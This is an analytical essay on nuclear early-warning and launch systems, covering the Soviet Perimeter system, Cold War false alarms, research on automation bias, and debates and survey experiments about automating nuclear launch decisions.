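The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a Soviet machine destroys the world because nobody has told the Americans about it. The film's joke applies to real deterrence, because an enemy who doesn't know that retaliation is guaranteed may still try to kill the leadership first.

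Secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, because only they needed to know about it. Secrecy also made the bunker, the radio station and the rockets harder to attack, because US planners would have needed their locations to target them.

Some Soviet officials considered using the system as a deterrent. Podvig describes documents that include a proposal to activate the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notify the adversary. This would have made a public threat out of a system kept private as a safeguard, and the leadership did not adopt the proposal.

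The Soviet government tried to convince the United States that retaliation was certain. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that officials at every level repeated that the country would answer even one nuclear weapon with full force. He said this was propaganda, and that the leaders would actually have met to discuss what to do. Such declarations can deter an attack without revealing how the command system works, but an enemy may not believe them. Disclosing Perimeter would have made the threat more credible and the system more vulnerable.

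### Did the rockets signal crews or launch missiles?

The Soviet rockets appear not to have needed launch crews, whereas ERCS relied on crews to check the message and turn the keys. Podvig writes that the Soviet rockets could send the launch command directly to individual silos, bypassing every intermediate level of command. Danilevich spoke of an automatic signal, and Kataev described rockets that transmitted to particular groups of silos. Blair says that even the mobile missiles on trucks would have fired without their crews, but this claim has less support because the other accounts concern silos.

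Danilevich thought the two countries had built the same type of system and that the Americans had built theirs first. When Hines pointed out that ERCS needed someone to push a button, Danilevich replied, "Yes, that's right." It isn't clear whether he was agreeing about the American system or describing his own. In both countries, though, the broadcast itself was automatic.

The absence of crews at the receiving end matters a great deal for negative control, because people had to catch any mistake before the command rocket launched. The codes provided some protection. If Blair is right that the General Staff supplied part of the unlock code only when it activated the system, a command rocket launched by accident in peacetime should have had no working order to send.

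That arrangement protected against accidents and junior officers, but not necessarily against the General Staff. Blair wrote that the Russian military held all the codes it needed to order a full attack and did not have to get any from the president. Podvig says that the preliminary command requires authorization from the national leadership. Both statements can be true, because the rules can require authorization even if the equipment would work without it.

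The direct link also strengthened positive control, because it did not depend on crews surviving at every launch site or on their willingness to fire after learning that their country had been destroyed. Blair compares Perimeter to US pre-delegation, which applied under similar conditions but gave authority to more people and used less machinery.

### Does Perimeter still exist?

Perimeter is probably still in use in some form. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernize the system and keep it on alert. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Neither statement establishes whether the same rockets, sensors and procedures remain in use.

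Podvig thinks today's command procedure may differ in some respects from the Soviet one, but its basic operation has probably stayed the same because the reasons for it have not changed. Russia's published doctrine, however, leaves more room for a fast response. The 2020 version lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Russia may have included these passages partly to make an attacker less certain, so they do not prove that it now prefers to launch on warning. Even if it does, Perimeter would still be useful if an attack killed the leaders before they could act.

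Russian politicians have become more open about the system. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, told Donald Trump in a Telegram post to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Medvedev's post contained no technical information and no claim that Russia had activated anything. He was using the system's reputation as a threat, which Soviet leaders had chosen not to do when they kept it secret.

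## How well have people checked automated warnings?

People caught every publicly known false warning of nuclear attack before anyone ordered a launch. In the best-documented American cases, they did so within minutes by checking whether satellites and radars had detected the missiles a computer was reporting. But those checks took place in peacetime, when few officers expected an attack. Research on automated advice suggests that people question a machine less as it becomes more reliable.

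Checking warnings matters most to a country that may launch on warning, because its leaders would act on sensor evidence alone. Leaders who can wait for nuclear explosions to confirm an attack have less need to rely on automated warnings. Perimeter was meant to let Soviet leaders wait in this way.

### How many minutes are there?

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives the warning times of the US sensors that entered service in the 1960s and 1970s. To escape, the US silo missiles must launch before the attacking warheads arrive, and Blair estimated that they could all be gone within five minutes of the president's order. The remaining time must cover assessing the warning, finding the president, explaining the options and deciding.

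| Source of warning | Time before impact | Time left for everything but the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch from Russia | 25 to 30 minutes | 20 to 25 minutes |
| Northern radars detect the same missiles | About 15 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Coastal radars detect a missile from a nearby submarine | 3 to 7 minutes | 2 minutes at most |

Officers who wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning lose at least ten minutes of the time available to respond. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. These figures come from different decades, so the comparison is rough.

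A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves almost no time to check the warning. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, once took a call from the Pentagon about a reported missile launch off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the alarm of 3 October 1979. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, records that a radar at Mount Hebo wrongly classified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile that day.

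### Is launch on warning a hidden form of automation?

Critics of launch on warning say it leaves the decision to a person in name only. If the only evidence is a sensor reading and there is time for one short briefing, the reading may largely determine the decision. Blair, who described the US response to an apparent attack as a prepared script, also thought the safeguards had weakened. As the National Security Archive summarises his view, US procedure used to depend on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. That changed in the late 1970s, when war plans gained an option to launch under attack.

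The main argument for keeping the option to launch on warning is that silo missiles cannot move. An attacker who knew the United States would never do so could plan to destroy them in the ground, while one who is unsure has to expect that the silos may be empty. Having the option doesn't oblige a president to use it. Some defenders also think critics exaggerate the danger. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, rejects the claim that false warnings nearly led the United States to war.

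The argument is stronger for deterrence than for actual use. A president could still retaliate with submarines, so launching on a doubtful warning would risk a nuclear war to save one part of the force.

Soviet planners had less to gain from the option. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no forward radars to detect missiles early. Its satellites could confirm an attack independently but did not allow more time for a decision. In the 1970s US missiles were also too inaccurate to destroy most of the Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union was under less pressure to use its missiles before losing them.

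### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD's computer automatically sent the same picture to Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's war room, and command centres in Canada and Britain.

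*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation, most of it written by Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data straight from the sensors, and within 60 seconds they noticed that it did not fit a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working, and detected none of the 200-odd submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

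The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which is one level below the conference that brings in the president. Brown reported that the participants judged the attack false in under six minutes and saw no need to escalate. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that it was confident no attack was under way. The two response times may refer to different decisions.

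Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts differ on the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that none of them went to a higher alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says US bombers and missiles were on "full alert", which is the least likely version. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown had the best access to the records but also the strongest motive to reassure. His account and PBS's could both be true of the missile crews if a preliminary warning didn't count as a change of alert, but they would still conflict on the bombers.

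According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers in November 1979 when its output "inexplicably" reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, so the usual explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, is too simple. Defense Secretary Harold Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination. NORAD then built a separate test site in Colorado Springs, which the GAO expected to prevent a repeat.

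### June 1980: the failed chip

NORAD's computers regularly sent messages that gave the number of missiles launched, normally "000". In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw warnings of 2 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and then of 200.

The officers again compared the count with the sensors, which showed nothing unusual. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alarms in *Report on Recent False Alerts* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The Harvard Crimson's *how likely is accidental nuclear war* reports their finding that it took only a few minutes to establish that there was no attack. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Bomber crews started their engines, and the president's command aircraft taxied into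 position but stayed on the ground. A Pacific command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The same component had set off a six-second alarm on 28 May, which staff dismissed at once. After 3 June, engineers changed the computer program so that it would recognise the error if it recurred. The error recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the system to find the fault, but the new code did not identify it immediately and people had to catch it again. Some bomber crews again started their engines, as Odom reported that day in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

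Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. It probably happened on 3 June 1980, because the conference that night took place in the early morning, Odom later wrote that he had monitored the call, and the figure 2,200 contains only twos and zeros.

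Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might produce another false alert, but he had confidence in the people reading the data. Time quoted an assurance that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for faults in the system's design, and that the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

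It was quite possible for a NORAD computer failure to coincide with a real missile launch. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If NORAD's computer had failed that night, the sensors would also have shown missiles in flight, and officers would have had to argue about how many there were and where they were going.

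### September 1983: did Petrov save the world?

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had been in formal service for nine months reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported four more, and the alarm changed to "missile attack". A siren sounded and a red screen flashed. The officer in charge was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. Podvig does not say exactly how long this took. According to Podvig, Petrov later explained that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, that a real one would have used far more missiles, and that the new system had yet to prove itself. Horowitz and colleagues record that Petrov nevertheless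 put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig's evidence indicates that the computer sent the alarm automatically to the next command centre, and that it seems to have reached the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. This contradicts the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the claim that he kept it from them. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no sign that its officers were preparing to treat this one as real. If they had, they would probably have done no more than arrange the preliminary command, which would have readied the forces without launching anything. Podvig thinks others would probably have recognised the alarm as false without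 Petrov.

Stanislav Petrov made a sound judgment when he reported the Soviet satellite warning of September 1983 as a false alarm, and it helped. His judgment was one of several checks, and Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. An officer in his position would have mattered much more if the Soviet Union had been ready to launch on a satellite warning alone. Claims about what other officers would have done in his place are guesses, because those officers never had to decide.

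Podvig also doubts the well-known story that Boris Yeltsin used the nuclear briefcase when radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. No disinterested source has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that, the following day, officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked.

### What is one alarm worth?

Even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 occasions without one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

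(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent

Ten million such occasions would include 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

If a second sensor of the same quality makes errors unrelated to the first's, it will repeat only one in 10,000 of the first sensor's 1,000 false alarms, or 0.1 of an alarm on average. Both sensors detect 98 of the 100 attacks, so when both sound, the chance of a real attack is 98 in 98.1, or 99.9 percent. This is why the United States relies on both satellites and radars.

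The gain disappears quickly if one fault can deceive both sensors, or the computer that displays them.

| Share of false alarms that come from a shared fault | Chance of a real attack when both sensors sound |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 100 | About 91 percent |
| 1 in 10 | About 50 percent |
| All | About 9 percent |

In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were independent, but their data passed through the same computers in Cheyenne Mountain, where the errors arose. A second screen fed by those computers would have added no information. The officers who solved the problem looked at data that had not passed through those computers. If one sensor raises an alarm and a second, independent sensor detects nothing, the chance that the attack is real is about 0.1 percent, using the numbers above.

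The starting estimate matters just as much. If a crisis leads officers to think an attack is 100 times as likely, at 1 in 1,000, the same single alarm implies a 91 percent chance of attack. If a second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls only to 9 percent, which few leaders would find reassuring. Nobody knows the real prior chance, so the calculation can't establish how likely an attack is when an actual alarm sounds. But it does support Sagan's point that the same malfunction would be far more dangerous during a crisis.

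### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment. It leads people to miss a problem when the machine raises no alarm, or to act on an alarm or recommendation that is wrong.

Horowitz and colleagues summarise flight-simulator experiments in which participants with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than participants without one. Those with the aid overlooked problems it had not flagged, and sometimes followed it even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger.

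The same thing has happened in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases, the crew formally had the final decision to fire but trusted incorrect signals from its automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested whether future officers are as susceptible as other people. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to classify each picture of an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, others that it was still being tested. The comparison group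 was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for a cadet and 18 percent for a member of the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

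Cadets appear to have rejected good advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate their distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, so they should have received advice in about 520 easier rounds. The published count is 516 trials and therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

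The result is encouraging, but the experiment's conditions were very different from those in a warning centre. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They knew more about AI than the public group, which had taken the test three years earlier and included more women. The statistical model adjusts for several of these differences but cannot show that military training caused the better performance. The experiment also did not test whether people miss an attack when the machine gives no warning.

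Wrongly distrusting a computer can also lead to deaths. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026) revealed a more recent failure. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials found the error shortly before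 the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air and that one source thought the incident "almost started a war".

CNN did not establish how the analyst used the AI or how anyone discovered the mistake, so Keating goes too far in calling this a textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. This is a harder problem than a false alarm on a screen, because a commander who receives an analyst's written report may not know that it contains a machine's output to check, whereas officers in 1979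 knew they were looking at a computer's output.

### What a real check needs

A person can check a machine only with information that did not come from it. The officers in 1979 and 1980 had direct sensor data, and the cadets had the picture in front of them. Petrov had the satellite's visual image, a weaker check because it came from the same satellite system as the alarm. The Patriot crews decided whether to fire, but they relied on the radar system that had produced the error.

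Checking also takes time. The false warning of an attack in 1979 took six minutes to dismiss. Satellites detect a launch from Russia early enough to allow a check of that length, but the same check would use up all or most of the warning time for a missile from a nearby submarine. Better sensors help, but a government can gain more by planning so that nobody has to launch before the check is finished.

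The person checking a warning needs the authority to reject it early in the chain. The officers in the 1979 conference could declare the warning false without asking the president. Once a launch order exists, the crew at a Minuteman launch control centre checks only whether it is authentic. The Patriot shootings show that the authority to reject a warning has little effect if the people who hold it expect the machine to be right.

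Operators need practice in doubting automated warnings. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that one division obeyed and all the others recognised the mistake. Soviet officers had learned from experience that their equipment was unreliable, so they doubted surprising signals. More reliable equipment would take that experience away. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes machine-learning software meant to reduce false missile tracks. If it works, operators will see fewer false alarms and have less reason to suspect the next one.

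Training can replace some of the lost experience, and Patriot crews now rehearse situations like those of 2003. Nuclear warning crews need a more difficult balance, because an officer who has learned to dismiss alarms may dismiss a real one. Rehearsals can also cause false alarms. The simulated attack of 1979 came from test software. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander set off an alarm at the General Staff by showing a visiting official the system in training mode. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

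## Would automating the launch decision strengthen deterrence?

Automating the launch decision would probably add little to deterrence for a country that keeps missile submarines at sea, and it would create a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake. Supporters want a machine that guarantees retaliation even if an attack kills the leadership. A separate argument, from bargaining theory, is that a government can make its threats more believable by giving up control over them. Survey experiments in Britain lend this argument some support, but the effects were modest and inconsistent.

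### The case for an American dead hand

The deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known proposal in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), which suggested that the United States may need an AI system that detects an attack, chooses a response and orders it.

Their argument starts with the shrinking of warning time. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, according to a RAND engineer they quote. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them.

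They then argue that an enemy could open an attack with such missiles, destroying command posts and communications before the president could decide anything. Deterrence depends on the enemy believing that it cannot prevent retaliation, so a slow and fragile command system might tempt it to strike. A machine that could respond in time would remove that temptation.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies and found fault with each. The United States could put more of its missiles on trucks and trains so that they would survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, which they called antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals to give them equally little warning and a reason to negotiate, but this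 would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part. They also called AI "no panacea" and pointed out that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, explained how the system would work:

1. In peacetime, a newly elected president goes through possible attacks with advisers and picks a response to each. Staff enter the choices into the system.
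2. In manual mode, the system analyses warning data and shows the president the earlier choice that best fits the attack. The president still decides.
3. In automatic mode, the system detects incoming weapons, finds the closest scenario and authorizes the response itself.

In a crisis the president could switch the system from manual to automatic and tell the enemy so. As a safeguard, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment before the system passed it on. If they disagreed, a person would step in.

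The president would choose the list of responses, but in automatic mode the machine would still decide whether an attack was real and which scenario it resembled. The proposal would therefore give AI authority over part of the decision, although its proponents say it avoids this. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the whole problem was whether the attack was real.

Manual mode is easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so a president might face the launch decision without ever having practised it. Thinking through the options beforehand would help and does not require automatic launch.

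### Are the new weapons really faster?

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, answered the 2019 article within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He concluded that Russia's new weapons change little. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on a missile, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary warhead, so it gives leaders more time. They might not know where each glider would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but cannot reach Strategic Command's inland headquarters in Nebraska. In O'Brien's view, Russia built these weapons mainly to get past missile defences.

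O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast endanger Washington, but says the danger is decades old and no greater than in the Cold War. That is only partly reassuring, because John Harvey, the former Pentagon official, thought Cold War planners had never adequately solved the problem. O'Brien also does not discuss hypersonic cruise missiles, the source of the six-minute figure.

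Even if warning time is shrinking, a faster computer solves only part of the problem, because it can speed up the analysis of a signal only after a sensor has detected something. If radar missed a stealthy cruise missile, an automatic system would have no more warning than human operators and could respond only after the first explosion.

### Would retaliation fail without a machine?

Submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington and the silos, so the United States can retaliate without reacting quickly. But there might be no order from the president or a successor. Reacting faster would do little to solve that problem, which requires a surviving person with authority and a working radio.

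Michael Depp and Paul Scharre reach the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024). They want the United States to respond to new threats by strengthening its second-strike capability "rather than gambling humanity's future on an algorithm", and to declare that it will never build a dead-hand system.

Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on a second strike because many Americans would die first. This objection applies nearly as well to their own proposal, because launching sooner would not stop the warheads already on their way. It might destroy some weapons the enemy had not yet fired, but either approach saves lives mainly by deterring the attack.

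Their proposal also goes further than their argument requires. They say an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, which they think gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to ride out a first strike. But Perimeter, by most accounts, waited for nuclear explosions and left the last step to officers. In automatic mode, the proposed system could respond with no officer involved while the attacking weapons were still in flight. That would automate launch on warning, which Perimeter was meant to make unnecessary.

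### An error that nobody can reverse

Automated trading helped cause the "flash crash" of 2010, in which US share prices plunged within minutes and later recovered. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast this with nuclear weapons, where even one mistaken strike would do irreversible damage. Neither the United States nor Russia can destroy its own missiles in flight.

An automatic system would therefore reduce the risk of nuclear war only if it prevented more wars than it started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy would attack in 1 of every 1,000 severe crises, and that the system would deter half of those attacks. It would then prevent one war in every 2,000 crises, and would make nuclear war more likely if it launched by mistake more often than that.

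Submarines make the test harder for an automated system to pass. If submarines already deter so well that the enemy would attack in only 1 of 100,000 crises, the same automated system would have to launch by mistake in fewer than 1 of 200,000 crises. Engineers could estimate part of the error rate by testing, though without data from real attacks, but nobody can measure how many attacks the system would deter.

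O'Brien gives reasons to expect more errors in a crisis than in tests. Before fighting starts, an enemy may feed false or misleading data to US sensors just to hide what it is doing. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the satellites and communication links that supply the data, perhaps as part of a conventional war. A Go program always has the position of every piece, but a warning system under attack would lack the data to tell whether a satellite that stopped transmitting had failed or been destroyed. O'Brien adds that if designers made the system tolerant enough to ignore such losses, it might be no better than the people it replaced.

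Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some mistakes, but not an error in data that all of them used. Extra screens would not have helped in 1979 for the same reason, since the same computers fed them all. A person would step in when the algorithms disagree, but disagreement is most likely when the evidence is unclear, which is also when a person would need the most time. If there is enough time for that person to work out the answer, automatic launch was unnecessary, and if there isn't, the promised retaliation may not come in time.

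Hackers could also attack the system, either to block retaliation or to trigger a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave some teams the ability to hack an opponent's nuclear command system. Many teams used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

### How giving up control can make a threat believable

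An adversary may doubt that a country could retaliate after a surprise attack, but when a country makes nuclear threats over smaller stakes, the doubt is about its willingness to carry them out. If the other side can retaliate, a government that threatens nuclear war over a border dispute is also threatening its own destruction, so the other side may not believe the threat.

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way to make a threat credible even when carrying it out would destroy both sides, which Schwartz and Horowitz summarise. If two climbers are roped together on a cliff, one cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But that climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards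 each other and the first to swerve loses, the equivalent is to throw away the steering wheel. The other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash, because the first no longer can.

The threat can work even if the risk is fairly small. Let V be what the target would lose by giving in, L what it would lose in a nuclear attack, and p the chance of an attack if it refuses. A target that simply compares expected losses gives in when

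p × L > V, or p > V / L

If a nuclear attack would be 50 times as bad as giving in, a risk above 2 percent is enough to make giving in the better choice. Governments can raise this risk by making public threats, putting forces on high alert or giving launch authority to junior commanders. With all these methods, a person could still decide at the last moment that launching isn't worth it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation goes further, because a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to.

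Sceptics doubt that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India did not. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that threats of this kind succeed.

An automated commitment to launch is also hard to prove, because an enemy cannot see what a computer program will do. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel does so where the other driver can see it. Horowitz and colleagues compare a software commitment that has not been demonstrated to tearing out the wheel and being unable to throw it out of the window, so the driver loses control and gains nothing.

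Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that a government is very unlikely to show an enemy its source code, because the code might reveal a weakness. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to claim automation they do not have. Schwartz and Horowitz think a half-believed claim could still be effective, and the formula above supports this, since any increase in p makes the target more likely to give in. They expect such claims to be more plausible from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army.

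In Lowther and McGiffin's design, the president can turn automatic mode on and presumably off, so an enemy might expect the president to turn it off rather than start a war over a limited stake. This option doesn't weaken the threat to retaliate after a decapitation strike, because nobody would be left to use it.

### Testing an automated threat on voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the bargaining argument in three surveys. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO that Britain is bound to help defend. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The warning came in three forms:

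- The *ambiguous* threat says that Russia could detect such an attack but does not mention using nuclear weapons.
- The *explicit* threat says that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.
- The *automated* threat adds that an AI system will launch the weapon by itself if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

The researchers first surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Each answered questions about the ambiguous threat, and then about either the explicit or the automated one, chosen at random. The automated version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. For a harder test in February 2024, with about 1,060 people, the researchers removed that sentence and its counterpart in the explicit version. In October 2024 they put the reworded scenario to 117 members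 of parliament, who read all three threats.

Explicit nuclear threats had a clearly larger effect than an ambiguous one. In the first survey, 35 percent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 percent after a threat that named nuclear weapons, whether automated or not. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 percent. MPs' answers shifted in the same direction, but by less.

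The table shows the effect of adding automation to an explicit threat. "Not significant" means a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher; not significant |
| Willingness to back down | Higher: 20 percent strongly opposed defying Russia, against 10.9 percent | Higher; not significant | Higher: support for defying Russia was about 9 points lower |
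| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch by accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher; not significant |

The later article reports an effect on public belief of over 13 points and mentions more than 1,000 citizens, so that estimate probably comes from the 2024 survey.

Automation made the public more likely to believe the threat, but its effect on their willingness to back down was clear only in the first survey. The MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat, although they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out.

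Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The formula alone would not produce that result, because it treats equal estimates alike however uncertain they are, so MPs would have to give the worst case extra weight. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs may have expected an unprecedented machine to be an easier excuse to give voters.

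The nine-point result deserves some caution because it amounts to a net change of about ten MPs and depends on how opinion is measured. On the full seven-point scale, the explicit threat moved MPs 0.39 points further towards backing down than the ambiguous one did, and automation moved them another 0.18, about a third of the total shift. When the researchers counted only whether each MP supported defying Russia, the total shift was 13.3 percentage points, of which automation apparently accounts for about two thirds. The simpler count can make a small change of opinion look large, because a small change can be enough to move an MP from support to opposition.

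### What the surveys can tell us about a crisis

The surveys randomized which threat people read, or the order in which MPs read the threats, so they give good evidence that the wording changed the answers. They also record reactions to automated nuclear threats, which historical cases cannot show because no country has ever openly made such a threat.

The surveys are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. In the scenario, British and US intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. In reality, that would be the hardest thing for Russia to prove, so the surveys measure how well an automated threat works once the target believes in it. Participants also answered alone and without consequences, whereas a prime minister would have advisers, allies and incoming intelligence, and could respond with a British threat.

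The answers suggest that people may not treat such estimates as literal odds. MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at nearly 40 percent after either explicit threat, yet on average they still leaned towards defying it. Some may have thought defending Estonia was worth that risk, while others may have given a number without imagining what it meant.

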